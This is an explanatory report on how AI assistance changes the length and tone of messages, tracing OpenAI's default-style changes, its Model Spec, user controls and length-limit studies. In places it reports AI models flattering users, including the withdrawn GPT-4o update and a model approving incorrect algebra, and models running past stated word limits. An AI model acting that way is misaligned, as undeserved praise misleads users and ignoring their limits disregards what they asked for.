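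Labels also differ in how much AI help they describe. Zhu and Molnar compared a sender who wrote every word with one who wrote none, which makes the penalty look larger than it would be for someone who asked a chatbot to edit two sentences. They cite research by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI for an apology, but the effect was weaker if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

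Together, the results suggest that recipients mind most when they learn that AI did much of the writing in a message meant to show personal feeling, and least when the message is practical and the help was slight. No experiment has varied the purpose, the amount of help and the closeness of the relationship at once, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### The workslop survey

The best-known figures on the time that recipients lose come from a survey about *workslop*, which the researchers define as AI-generated work that looks good but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task" (Fortune, 2025). BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received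 and that they lost 1 hour 56 minutes to each incident.

BetterUp converts this into $186 a month for each affected employee. If 40% of a 10,000-person company were affected, the total would be about $8.9 million a year (4,000 × $186 × 12), which BetterUp rounds up to $9 million.

According to AB magazine, the nearly two hours are only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the cost falls in proportion, the extra loss for the same company is about $1.5 million, a sixth of the advertised figure.

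There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. BetterUp is a training and coaching company, as Coacci (2025) notes in Fortune, so it stands to gain if employers decide that their staff need help using AI well. Respondents had to remember incidents, estimate the time involved, and judge whether AI was responsible. Hohenstein and colleagues found that people are poor at that last judgement even with short canned replies, so some of the work respondents blamed on AI may have been ordinary bad work by a colleague. The definition covers only poor AI-made work, so the survey can't show how much time good AI-made work saves.

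Workslop is not always verbose. Coacci describes it as long-winded, but BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* also lists "overly tightened summaries" and code without context. A recipient may spend two hours on a half-page summary because it leaves out the figures. The survey measures the cost of dealing with inadequate work, and reading surplus words is probably a small part of that cost.

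### Do recipients read longer messages?

AI assistance makes messages longer. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on mobile phones, replies were 1.77 times as long when AI drafted the whole message as when people wrote without AI, and about 1.27 times as long when AI suggested individual sentences.

The 90 extra words in the padded note to Sam take one recipient about 22 seconds to read. If a manager sends 90 surplus words to 200 employees and they all read them, they spend a total of 75 minutes on words the manager might have cut in two.

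That calculation assumes that recipients read everything. They might skim, miss the new deadline, or leave the email for later and forget it. No published experiment appears to test directly whether people read longer assisted messages less thoroughly or answer them later. Röttger and colleagues closely matched the lengths of their texts, and the label experiments used the same text throughout, so none of these studies can answer the question.

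Research on ordinary email gives only indirect evidence of how recipients react to assisted messages. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who answer business emails quickly seem more credible, and that as people receive more email, they answer a smaller share of it and write shorter replies. An assistant that helps a user answer the same day could therefore earn the user some goodwill, even if the reply is too long. If everyone in an office uses one, the extra email could make each message less likely to get an answer.

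A workplace could test this fairly easily by sending staff, at random, either a short or a padded version of the same request, with identical facts and no mention of AI. It could then record who replied, how soon, and whether they did what the message asked. A third version, as long as the padded one but without the effusive language, would show whether length or tone caused any difference.

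## What have developers changed in the default length and tone?

OpenAI publishes dated notes on changes to ChatGPT's default style, so outsiders can track them. Since August 2025 it has made the default warmer, then less emotional, then shorter, sometimes changing direction within weeks. Claude's and Gemini's defaults may have changed differently.

The table lists the main changes. Every row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* except the last, which comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's announcements. The "Instant" models are the faster ones that answer most everyday questions.

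| Date | Model | What OpenAI set out to change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and more familiar |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that suits the context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured, with the important information first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dramatic statements |
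| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Shorter, with fewer emojis and follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6, mainly for non-paying users | More concise and less flattering |

These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its aims. The notes don't include measurements of length or tone before and after each change.

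### GPT-5 was too cold

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described its standard style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Users told the company that GPT-5 seemed too reserved and professional. On 12 August, OpenAI returned the older GPT-4o to the model menu for all paying customers, and three days later it made GPT-5 warmer.

Less than four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, so this time OpenAI explained what it meant by warmth. The model would make small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", and briefly recognise the user's circumstances when relevant. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". It reported no increase in sycophancy over the original GPT-5 in its internal tests.

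That definition depends partly on how the praise feels. "Great start" is undeserved praise for a poor first draft even if it sounds sincere, and a convincing false compliment may do more harm than an obvious one.

It is also unclear how much users value these phrases. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that wording such as "great question" had almost no effect on how people scored an answer. But those participants rated single answers from unfamiliar models, while many people who complained about GPT-5 had been talking to GPT-4o for months. They may have missed a familiar style more than any particular phrase.

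OpenAI went further in November with GPT-5.1, which it called "more enjoyable to talk to". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed. Some users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar.

### Unasked reassurance in GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 Instant, released in December 2025, kept the warmer tone. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to make it more conversational. On 10 February, it updated the model again to make the tone more measured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the second update "Not a huge change".

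When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant in March, it acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model could feel "cringe" because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. One phrase it wanted to remove was "Stop. Take a breath." In reply to a practical question, that phrase implies that the user is upset.

OpenAI did not explain where the habit came from. One possible source is its October 2025 update, which trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress and respond in supportive language.

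### Dating in San Francisco

OpenAI published answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco" to show how the models differ. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI calls that line unnecessary and unhelpful, and says GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight into the answer.

It doesn't quite do that. Its first sentence says that many "smart, attractive, socially capable people" struggle with dating in the city, usually not because anything is wrong with them, which is much the same reassurance applied to people in general instead of the user. A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the conclusion includes "Not a personal failure."

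The newer answer is also more than 40% longer. GPT-5.2 Instant made six numbered points in about 340 words, while GPT-5.3 Instant made nine in about 485. Both answers consist mostly of short bullet points about ambition, dating apps and people who plan to leave, and both end with several questions for the user.

GPT-5.3 Instant still makes assumptions about the user. It lists what the user wants from a relationship, "based on how you talk about relationships", and mentions that the user will soon move to New York. It may have taken these details from earlier conversations, but OpenAI doesn't show any. If it did, some users might find the remarks perceptive and others might find them intrusive.

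In OpenAI's example, the newer model's answer omits a line that told the user how they felt, and its opening is easier to accept from a stranger. The answer is no shorter, though, and it still reassures the user. Because OpenAI chose the example, it doesn't show how often the older model wrote this way or how much less often the newer one does.

The same announcement includes one creative writing example, a short poem about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work, with a version from each model. GPT-5.2 Instant's version ends with the man's hands trembling from "tenderness" as he leaves his life's work behind. GPT-5.3 Instant's version mentions a chipped blue rail, a dog at a gate and forty years of other people's news, and ends with a mailbox emoji. OpenAI prefers the second version because it builds emotion from observed detail. Professional writers made similar changes when they edited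 purple prose for Chakrabarty and colleagues. The second version is also about 50% longer, at roughly 134 words against 89.

### The 30.2% figure

OpenAI made shorter responses a main selling point of its next default model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promises "tighter" responses that keep their substance and warmth but have less verbosity and formatting and fewer gratuitous emojis. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* quotes the company as saying that the model "matches the scale of the task".

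The launch figures of 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines compare a single pair of answers and are not averages. They appear in the Malay version of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), in a caption below an example in which a user asks how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping all the time". The percentages that OpenAI gives for the model's general performance are about accuracy, such as 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions.

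The figure for words doesn't match the published text, even for this example. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer has about 165 words, 36% fewer than the about 258 in GPT-5.3 Instant's. OpenAI may have counted differently or edited the answers after counting.

Both answers offer five lines that the user could say to the coworker, so the example contains drafts as well as advice. The five lines shrank from about 88 words to 65, and the text around them from about 170 to 100, so three-quarters of the reduction came from text that only the user would read. The older model explained why most of its lines would work, listed things to avoid, and offered to tailor a line if the user described the coworker, nearly all of which the newer model left out.

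OpenAI acknowledges in the caption that the older answer was more complete, especially on what not to do, but considers it overbuilt for a casual question. That seems reasonable here, but not necessarily for someone preparing a formal complaint about a colleague, who might find the list of things to avoid the most useful part.

A shorter answer can still approve a user's work too soon. In another example from the launch, a user shares some algebra and asks, "look okay?" Both models first say that it is correct, with GPT-5.5 Instant opening with "Yes", and then find that the solution doesn't work. GPT-5.5 Instant gives the better answer because it goes on to find the error and solve the equation.

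Twenty-three days after launching the model, OpenAI released an update to reduce overly long and bullet-heavy responses, and in June it tried to make the formatting less formulaic. Either the first version was still too wordy for many users, or OpenAI had found a better balance.

Changing the length of a model's responses can have unexpected effects. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve response length. The company withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had flagged more of the content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI did not explain the connection, but Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate.

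### The autumn 2026 models

GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's main chat on 7 October 2026. It could mix text with diagrams, comparisons and small interactive tools, or answer in plain text when that worked best. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced an update to make GPT-6's responses more concise and less flattering.

The update applied to people who use ChatGPT without signing in, those on the free plan, and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when users reach their message limit. Releasebot quotes OpenAI as saying that the main GPT-6 model on those plans is "unchanged".

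ChatGPT therefore has more than one default, and how wordy it is may depend on what the user pays. OpenAI has not given its reason. The most likely one is technical. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol, and Luna may have been the wordier model. Cost is another possible reason, because generating text is expensive. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a related model, OpenAI charges software developers five times as much for each token the model writes as for each new token it reads.

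In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did better than their predecessors on demanding tasks while generating fewer output tokens. The answers users see may not be shorter, since output tokens can include hidden reasoning.

### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI also publishes the *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. Its guidance on style has changed several times. *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) includes the instruction "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". These aims often conflict, and the instruction doesn't specify which takes priority. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

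By October 2025, the document also included examples of what not to do. In that version, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" when people ask for feedback, instead of handing out praise. One example concerns a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The answer OpenAI marks as wrong calls the poem vivid and evocative but doesn't mention that it breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

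The answer OpenAI approved does mention the pattern, but it is about 160 words long, compared with 50 for the rejected one. It praises the poem's specificity, simplicity and contrast, suggests adding the hum of the air conditioning, and concludes that the haiku is "a unique and evocative moment". A model that learned from this example could become slightly more candid and much wordier.

In another example, a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, and the assistant immediately writes one that calls his love "a guiding light that brightens every corner of my life". OpenAI marks this as a violation because a generic card doesn't help much. The approved response asks whether the card should be romantic or funny, and whether the user has any memories to include. OpenAI objects to the lack of personal detail rather than the strength of feeling, so an equally effusive card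 that included the couple's own memories might pass.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also aims for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the company describes a "warm relationship" with users. Neither company's broad aim specifies how much sympathy an answer should include, for example when a user asks about a late train.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. The revision "retires most detailed style guidance", according to the announcement that Releasebot reproduces. OpenAI published the revision on the same day as the update that made GPT-6 more concise.

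OpenAI's earlier essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) suggests one reason for the cut. The company says some of the Spec's detailed rules made up for the limited intelligence of older models. Newer models, for example, had learned to show their working on hard calculations without being told. If current models judge length well by themselves, fixed rules about it could do more harm than good.

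But the essay also gives a good reason to keep the detail. OpenAI writes that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". A user who gets a gushing reply now has a harder time checking whether OpenAI intended it. The written rules were never a reliable guide to what ChatGPT does, though, because OpenAI says that they are usually up to three months ahead of its models and that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour.

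### Complaints about wordier models

Some users complained of longer answers while OpenAI was promising shorter ones. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collects Reddit posts from August 2026 about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. One Gemini user wrote that half or more of a response could be "poetry", with only one point in six relevant to the question. Users of Claude Opus 5 complained of "Claudish", a dense and jargon-heavy style, and one said they had to keep asking for summaries in simpler language.

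At least one user complained about Claude's drafts, calling the copy it wrote for them "largely unusable" despite strict instructions. Another user in the same discussion complained of both "word salad" and a ruder, more defensive tone when they disagreed with Claude. A warmer tone alone wouldn't have satisfied this second user, who also found the responses too long.

These posts are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to write them, collected by The AI Downside, a blog whose purpose is to document AI's faults. The blog widened its search from two days to a week because it had found too little. It also acknowledges that some users were happy with the models, and that one person who had accused Claude of "dementia" later withdrew the word and called the problem "bloat". People were still complaining about length in August 2026, but the posts can't show whether answers had become longer on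 average, and they were written before GPT-6 reached ChatGPT.

### Why one default cannot suit everyone

A developer has to choose a default before knowing who will use it or for what. OpenAI calls its defaults a "best guess" at what people want when they haven't said. When hundreds of millions of people use the same model, even a good guess will be wrong for many of them. Chen and colleagues roughly estimated that about 9% of people generally rate shorter answers higher, which would be nine million people in every hundred million.

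The same person also wants different responses to different questions. Someone might want a few words on the boiling point of water and several pages on a cancer diagnosis. Even a default perfectly tuned to the average person would be wrong for many of that person's questions.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, it acknowledged that ChatGPT could sound stilted or too literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean. A friendly English opening may sound strange in translation.

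OpenAI's partial solution is to treat tone and style as defaults that a model may adjust from context. If someone writes in short, casual sentences, the model can reply the same way. A user who wants to override truthfulness, however, has to do so explicitly.

Taking cues from the user's wording works better for replies than for drafts. A user in a hurry might type "tell sam report thurs not tues". The curt wording is a good sign that the user wants a short reply, but it is little help in working out how they want to address Sam. The model may have no information about their relationship, and a friendly greeting that suits one colleague could seem odd to another.

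Changing a default also takes something familiar away from users who liked the old style, even when the new one is better for most people. These users have more reason to complain than the others have to send thanks. OpenAI seems aware of this, as it said in March 2026 that it wanted to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent between updates.

### The missing evidence on satisfaction

OpenAI often says it changed the default because of user feedback, but it seldom publishes the feedback. In its announcements of the GPT-5, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 style changes, it didn't report what share of users preferred the new style, or whether people came back more often or edited their drafts less.

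OpenAI sometimes describes what test users liked. In November 2025 it said that they consistently preferred GPT-5.1 Pro to its predecessor, especially for help with writing, but it gave no percentage. In June 2025 it said that users had preferred an updated version of ChatGPT's search, and it listed longer responses among the known limitations. This preference fits the finding that people tend to choose longer answers, but the update also made the search more capable, so length may have had nothing to do with it.

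Some of OpenAI's claims are hard to interpret without the data. OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". But Scale AI found that users tended to choose answers that took longer to load. Both could be true, since a person may pick the slower of two answers in a comparison and still dislike waiting for every answer.

OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that check whether its models follow its written rules. The results show broad improvement over time. But the tests don't measure whether OpenAI guessed correctly what people would like, since a model can follow a rule about warmth perfectly and still irritate them.

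ChatGPT has had controls for warmth and enthusiasm since December 2025, and OpenAI could report how many people turn each one up or down. It published a similar figure in September 2026, when it justified changing the default privacy permissions for its health feature by reporting that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen the looser setting. People who change their settings aren't typical, but if a large majority of them moved a control in the same direction, that would suggest the default was wrong.

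A randomised comparison would be better evidence. OpenAI could keep some randomly chosen users on the old default for a month, then compare the two groups' ratings, how often they asked for a shorter version, and how much they cut from drafts before using them. Ratings alone would not be enough, because users who tried the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release also liked it. OpenAI would also have to ask recipients how the drafts affected them. Its announcements of these changes include no results from recipients.

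## What can users set for themselves, and does it work?

Users can ask an assistant to write less or to change its tone. Asking for less text usually produces shorter answers, but some current models still run well past a stated limit, and very short answers are sometimes less accurate. Researchers have tested tone settings much less, and there seems to be no public figure for how many people change one.

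### Types of control

The simplest control is a sentence in the prompt, but the user has to type it every time. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 so that users could state a preference once. Tech Monitor gave the example of asking for a formal tone. The table lists the main types of control.

| Control | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | "Under 40 words, and apologise once" | The current request |
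| Custom instructions | "Keep my emails short and plain" | Every chat |
| Style preset | "Professional" | Every chat |
| Graded setting | Less warmth | Every chat |
| One-click rewrite | "Shorten" or "Make friendlier" | The selected text |
| Developer setting | Low verbosity | Responses in a developer's app |
| Writing sample | A few of the user's old emails | Drafts in the user's style |

AI writing tools let users adjust tone and length in different ways. Claude's styles, introduced in November 2024, included a concise preset and could imitate writing the user uploaded. Apple's Writing Tools, released in October 2024, could make selected text friendlier, more professional or more concise. Gemini in Gmail had buttons to shorten, elaborate or formalise a draft. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook let users choose tone and length separately.

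With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave developers a direct control over response length, a *verbosity* parameter they can set to low, medium or high. People using the finished app may never see this setting. Developers can also cap the number of tokens in a response, but a cap only cuts the text off, possibly mid-sentence.

### ChatGPT's Characteristics

In December 2025, OpenAI added four settings to ChatGPT: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can choose more, less or the default for each, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). A month earlier, OpenAI had added three style presets, called Professional, Candid and Quirky.

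OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* mentions brevity among the things users can adjust, but as of September 2026 it described no setting for length. Choosing less warmth or enthusiasm is supposed to change the tone while keeping "the same response length and completeness".

OpenAI's examples follow this rule exactly. They all answer a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warmer and cooler answers each have 26 words, and the more and less enthusiastic answers each have 31. The warmer answer uses ten of its words to say "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way", while the cooler one instead recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics.

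Turning down ChatGPT's warmth can therefore make it gush less and fit more advice into the same space. To get shorter answers, users need to ask for them in the prompt or in custom instructions.

The examples on the help page are all replies to the user, not drafts. A user who turns down the warmth to avoid flattery might still want a condolence note to sound kind. The page doesn't say whether the setting would make the note colder too.

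The settings apply to the current chat and all new ones, which may be too broad. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), participants tried a prototype panel with controls for tone, style and length. They liked being able to change the tone of a finished response, but three wanted separate settings for each chat or type of conversation. One suggested putting a length control next to the box where users type.

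### Keeping to a word limit

Many models can write briefly if the user gives them a word range. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared critiques of images written by models and by people. Without a word range, the models wrote three to seven times as much as people, whose critiques averaged 54 words. When models were given a range of 50 to 150 words, 80% of their critiques stayed within it under one version of the prompt and 63% under another. The rest were all too long. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B always stayed within the range.

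Models are more likely to exceed a length limit when they have a lot to cover. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models long packets of documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. They warned in the prompt that graders would not see anything beyond the limit. Seven models never exceeded it, but 44% of all the briefs were too long.

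| Model | Average length | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 words | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 words | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 words | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 words | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 words | 30 of 30 |

The prompt also told the models to be "thorough and specific" and to cover twelve subjects, so its instructions conflicted. A user who asks for "a short but comprehensive summary" creates the same conflict.

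Upper limits are still easier to follow than exact lengths. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 older models with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. They scored exact-length requests out of 100 like this:

> score if too long = 100 × e^(−2 × excess)
>
> score if too short = 100 × e^(−5 × shortfall)

A response 20% longer than requested scores 67, while one 20% shorter scores 37. The researchers penalise short responses more because a user can delete extra words but can't easily supply missing ones. This makes sense for many tasks, but it is lenient towards the overlong responses that annoy people who want brevity.

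Only three of the 26 models averaged 60 or more when asked for an exact length, but 19 scored above 90 when given a maximum. Some of those high scores were easy to get, since few responses would reach a limit of several thousand words anyway. The models' estimates of their own word counts were also poor, and tended to be too low when the target was short and too high when it was long.

Newer models also often miss exact word counts. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The eleven models in the main analysis succeeded 49.5% of the time, although they missed by less than one word on average. An error that small would matter on a form with a strict word limit, but not in an email.

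The wording of a length request made a large difference to how often it worked. In a comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time. Moving the number to the end of a longer sentence reduced this to 36.7%, and rewording the request as "Avoid using any number of words other than N" reduced it to 33.8%. A user who wants a short draft should probably state the limit plainly and early.

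In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tested three models on targets of 300 and 600 words. With the help of a control system, the models missed the targets by an average of between 7% and 12%. Early trials had produced text that was too short, so the system set the requested length up to 40% above the target when the passage had to be simple. It also regenerated passages that were too long or too short, and needed about two attempts per passage.

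Models match a requested length less accurately when the text is very long. *StoryScope* (2026) includes stories with a median target of 5,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the requested length for 38.4% of them, and GPT-5.4 for 9.6%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote, on average, about half as many words as requested, so models don't always write too much.

These tests measure only length, so they don't show whether the model removed the right words. If a user asks for the 116-word note to Sam in 40 words, the assistant could keep "you are an absolutely amazing colleague" and drop the offer to discuss any problem. The user can prevent this by also saying what to leave out.

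### Does brevity make answers less accurate?

Asking for a short answer can make a model more likely to accept a false claim. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with questions based partly on satire and misleading posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A good answer has to explain that the story is false, which takes more words than naming a country.

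Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The researchers tested several wordings of the instruction, so a single phrase doesn't explain the result. The models are now more than a year and a half old, and newer ones may be less affected.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite result. Prompts that limited answers to under 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension raised the accuracy of large models from about 40% to 66%, while that of small models fell by about three points. Hakim argues that longer answers had led the large models into mistakes.

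That improvement applies only to 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim selected because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Almost any change to the prompt could produce some improvement on problems chosen for unusually bad results, so the experiment doesn't show that brevity makes large models more accurate in general. Asking for only the final answer worked less well than asking for a brief answer, so some of the explanation was useful.

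For longer documents, a word limit mainly reduces coverage. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed a 3,000-word limit on briefs, 18 of the 20 models scored higher. The average gain was about 0.1 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, but its briefs became three times as long.

The score gives credit for each point that expert planners listed and subtracts credit for specific mistakes. It doesn't account for the reader's time, so it can't show whether an officer would prefer the 7,000-word version. The gain is also partly artificial for models that ignored the limit, because the graders had seen only the first 3,000 words of their briefs. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.514 to 0.699 when the graders could read everything.

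The harm from shortening a response therefore depends on what is cut. A 30-word limit on the note to Sam removes nothing that Sam needs, but an answer about whether two medicines are safe together may need a warning that the user didn't know to ask for. Asking the assistant to "be brief, but correct me if I've got something wrong" might reduce the risk, though none of these studies tested it.

### How long an instruction lasts

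A user who asks for plain language at the start of a chat may find the effusive style back an hour later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research in which models followed their instructions less closely as a conversation grew longer. One proposed reason is that the original instruction becomes a smaller part of the text the model is processing. Models may then return to their default way of responding.

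The best-known figure is that models drift significantly within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that this came from an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to itself, so it is a poor guide to how long a current assistant will follow a person's instructions. The review also cites 2026 research that found the same kind of decline in several types of model, so the problem has not disappeared.

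The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far models' internal activity moves from their default assistant character. It moved furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. That stability may not help users who have asked for a blunter writing style, because they want the model to stay away from its default.

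*Persistent Personas?* (2025) is closer to that situation because it covers characters that researchers assigned to models. The characters faded faster when the conversation had a practical goal than when it was about the character. A tone instruction might therefore weaken during a long session of drafting emails.

None of this research measured how long an instruction like "keep it plain" continues to affect a current chatbot's drafts. Repeating the instruction with each important draft takes a few seconds, and the user then doesn't have to rely on an earlier one.

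### PersonaMail

Short labels such as "friendly" leave out much of what a sender wants. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write difficult emails with existing tools, including two commercial email assistants that offer a list of tones. Seven of the eight found these tone categories too rigid or not expressive enough. One participant always replaced "I hope this message finds you well", and another always cut wordy explanations, but the tools didn't save either preference.

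The researchers then built an email assistant that learns such preferences in several steps:

1. The user describes the purpose of the email, then answers questions about the situation, such as how well they know the recipient and who has more power.
2. The assistant writes a draft and divides it into parts, such as the greeting, the explanation and the closing.
3. The user can adjust each part separately, for example by making an excuse less detailed.
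4. When the user edits the text and explains why, the assistant saves the change as a "Quick Fix" for later emails.
5. The user can also save the answers about the situation and reuse them for similar recipients.

Sixteen people aged 23 to 32 tested PersonaMail against an ordinary combination of Gemini and Gmail. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person wrote one email with the ordinary tools and then three with PersonaMail. The table gives their average times.

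| Stage | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing what they wanted | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s | 4 min 18 s |
| Revising the draft | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Total | 15 min 24 s | 17 min 51 s | 8 min 55 s |

Participants rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for Gemini's. After revision, the ratings rose to 6.94 and 6.12. Participants also reported less mental effort with PersonaMail, rating it 3.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.18 for Gemini. Yao and colleagues describe the overall result as higher satisfaction, although their numerical measures covered draft quality, effort and time.

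Quick Fixes accounted for about a third of the revisions in the later emails. People used some of them to ask for less emotion in the drafts, with instructions such as "don't be so sappy", "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries".

The time savings are less certain. Everyone used Gemini and Gmail first, and the three PersonaMail tasks resembled one another. One participant, for example, wrote three refusals to people they were close to. By the third, they might have been faster with any tool, but no one wrote a second or third email with Gemini and Gmail for comparison. Participants also rated their own emails, so the study can't show whether recipients would have preferred them.

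Even nine minutes is a long time to spend on a note about a late report, so PersonaMail makes more sense for messages that people already agonise over, such as a request for a pay rise or a withdrawal from a conference.

### A style coach and writing samples

An assistant can also copy the user's style from something they have already written. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested this with 176 people. Each person wrote three texts of at least 200 words: a business email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach.

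The assistant, GPT-4o, suggested one sentence at a time and only when the writer asked. For half the participants, it first summarised a sample of their writing as five features, such as formality and sentence structure, and used these to shape its suggestions.

The main measure was *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a text is one's own. Participants answered four questions about it on seven-point scales. The researchers also measured workload, but not satisfaction. Two people and GPT-4o graded the texts.

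| Comparison | Ownership | Workload | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal with ordinary suggestions, against email alone | −1.03 | −0.88 | −0.28 |
| Cover letter with Emma, against email alone | −0.85 | −0.91 | −0.18 |
| With a writing sample, against without | +0.43 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The differences are in points on seven-point scales. The differences in workload and quality in the last row were not significant, nor was the difference in quality for the cover letter. Participants found writing with AI easier but felt the result was less their own. The writing sample restored a little under half of the lost sense of ownership. People with a sample also used about five percentage points more of the AI's text.

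Emma's effect is hard to judge because everyone used the assistant only for a cover letter. People may feel differently about a cover letter than about a business email, whether or not they use AI. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

The comparison between people who supplied a writing sample and people who didn't is stronger, because the researchers assigned them to groups at random. But those who supplied one could have found the suggestions more personal simply because they knew the assistant had read their writing. A better control group would also supply samples, which the assistant would then ignore.

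Matching a user's style also doesn't necessarily make the text less effusive. Without a sample of the user's writing, Emma's suggestions included "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". With a sample from one participant's formal personal statement, they included "it resonates with my passion for pushing boundaries". The researchers present the second as a good match for that writer, but many employers would find the two equally tiresome. A formal personal statement is also a poor guide to how someone writes to a friend.

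### Should developers leave it to users?

The best argument for user control is that no single default can suit everyone. A user who always jokes with Sam can mention that in the prompt. Controls also let users fix a problem immediately instead of waiting for OpenAI to change the default again.

Most people may never touch the settings, but nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check this. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) notes that researchers know little even about why people customise chatbots across different platforms. People who take part in a study of an email assistant have already agreed to try its controls, so the study can't show how many others would look for them.

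Someone who deletes "I hope this message finds you well" from every email has a preference that is easy to see and act on. This weakens another objection, which is that users misjudge what they want, as the office workers did about urgency, and that general warnings don't make them edit more.

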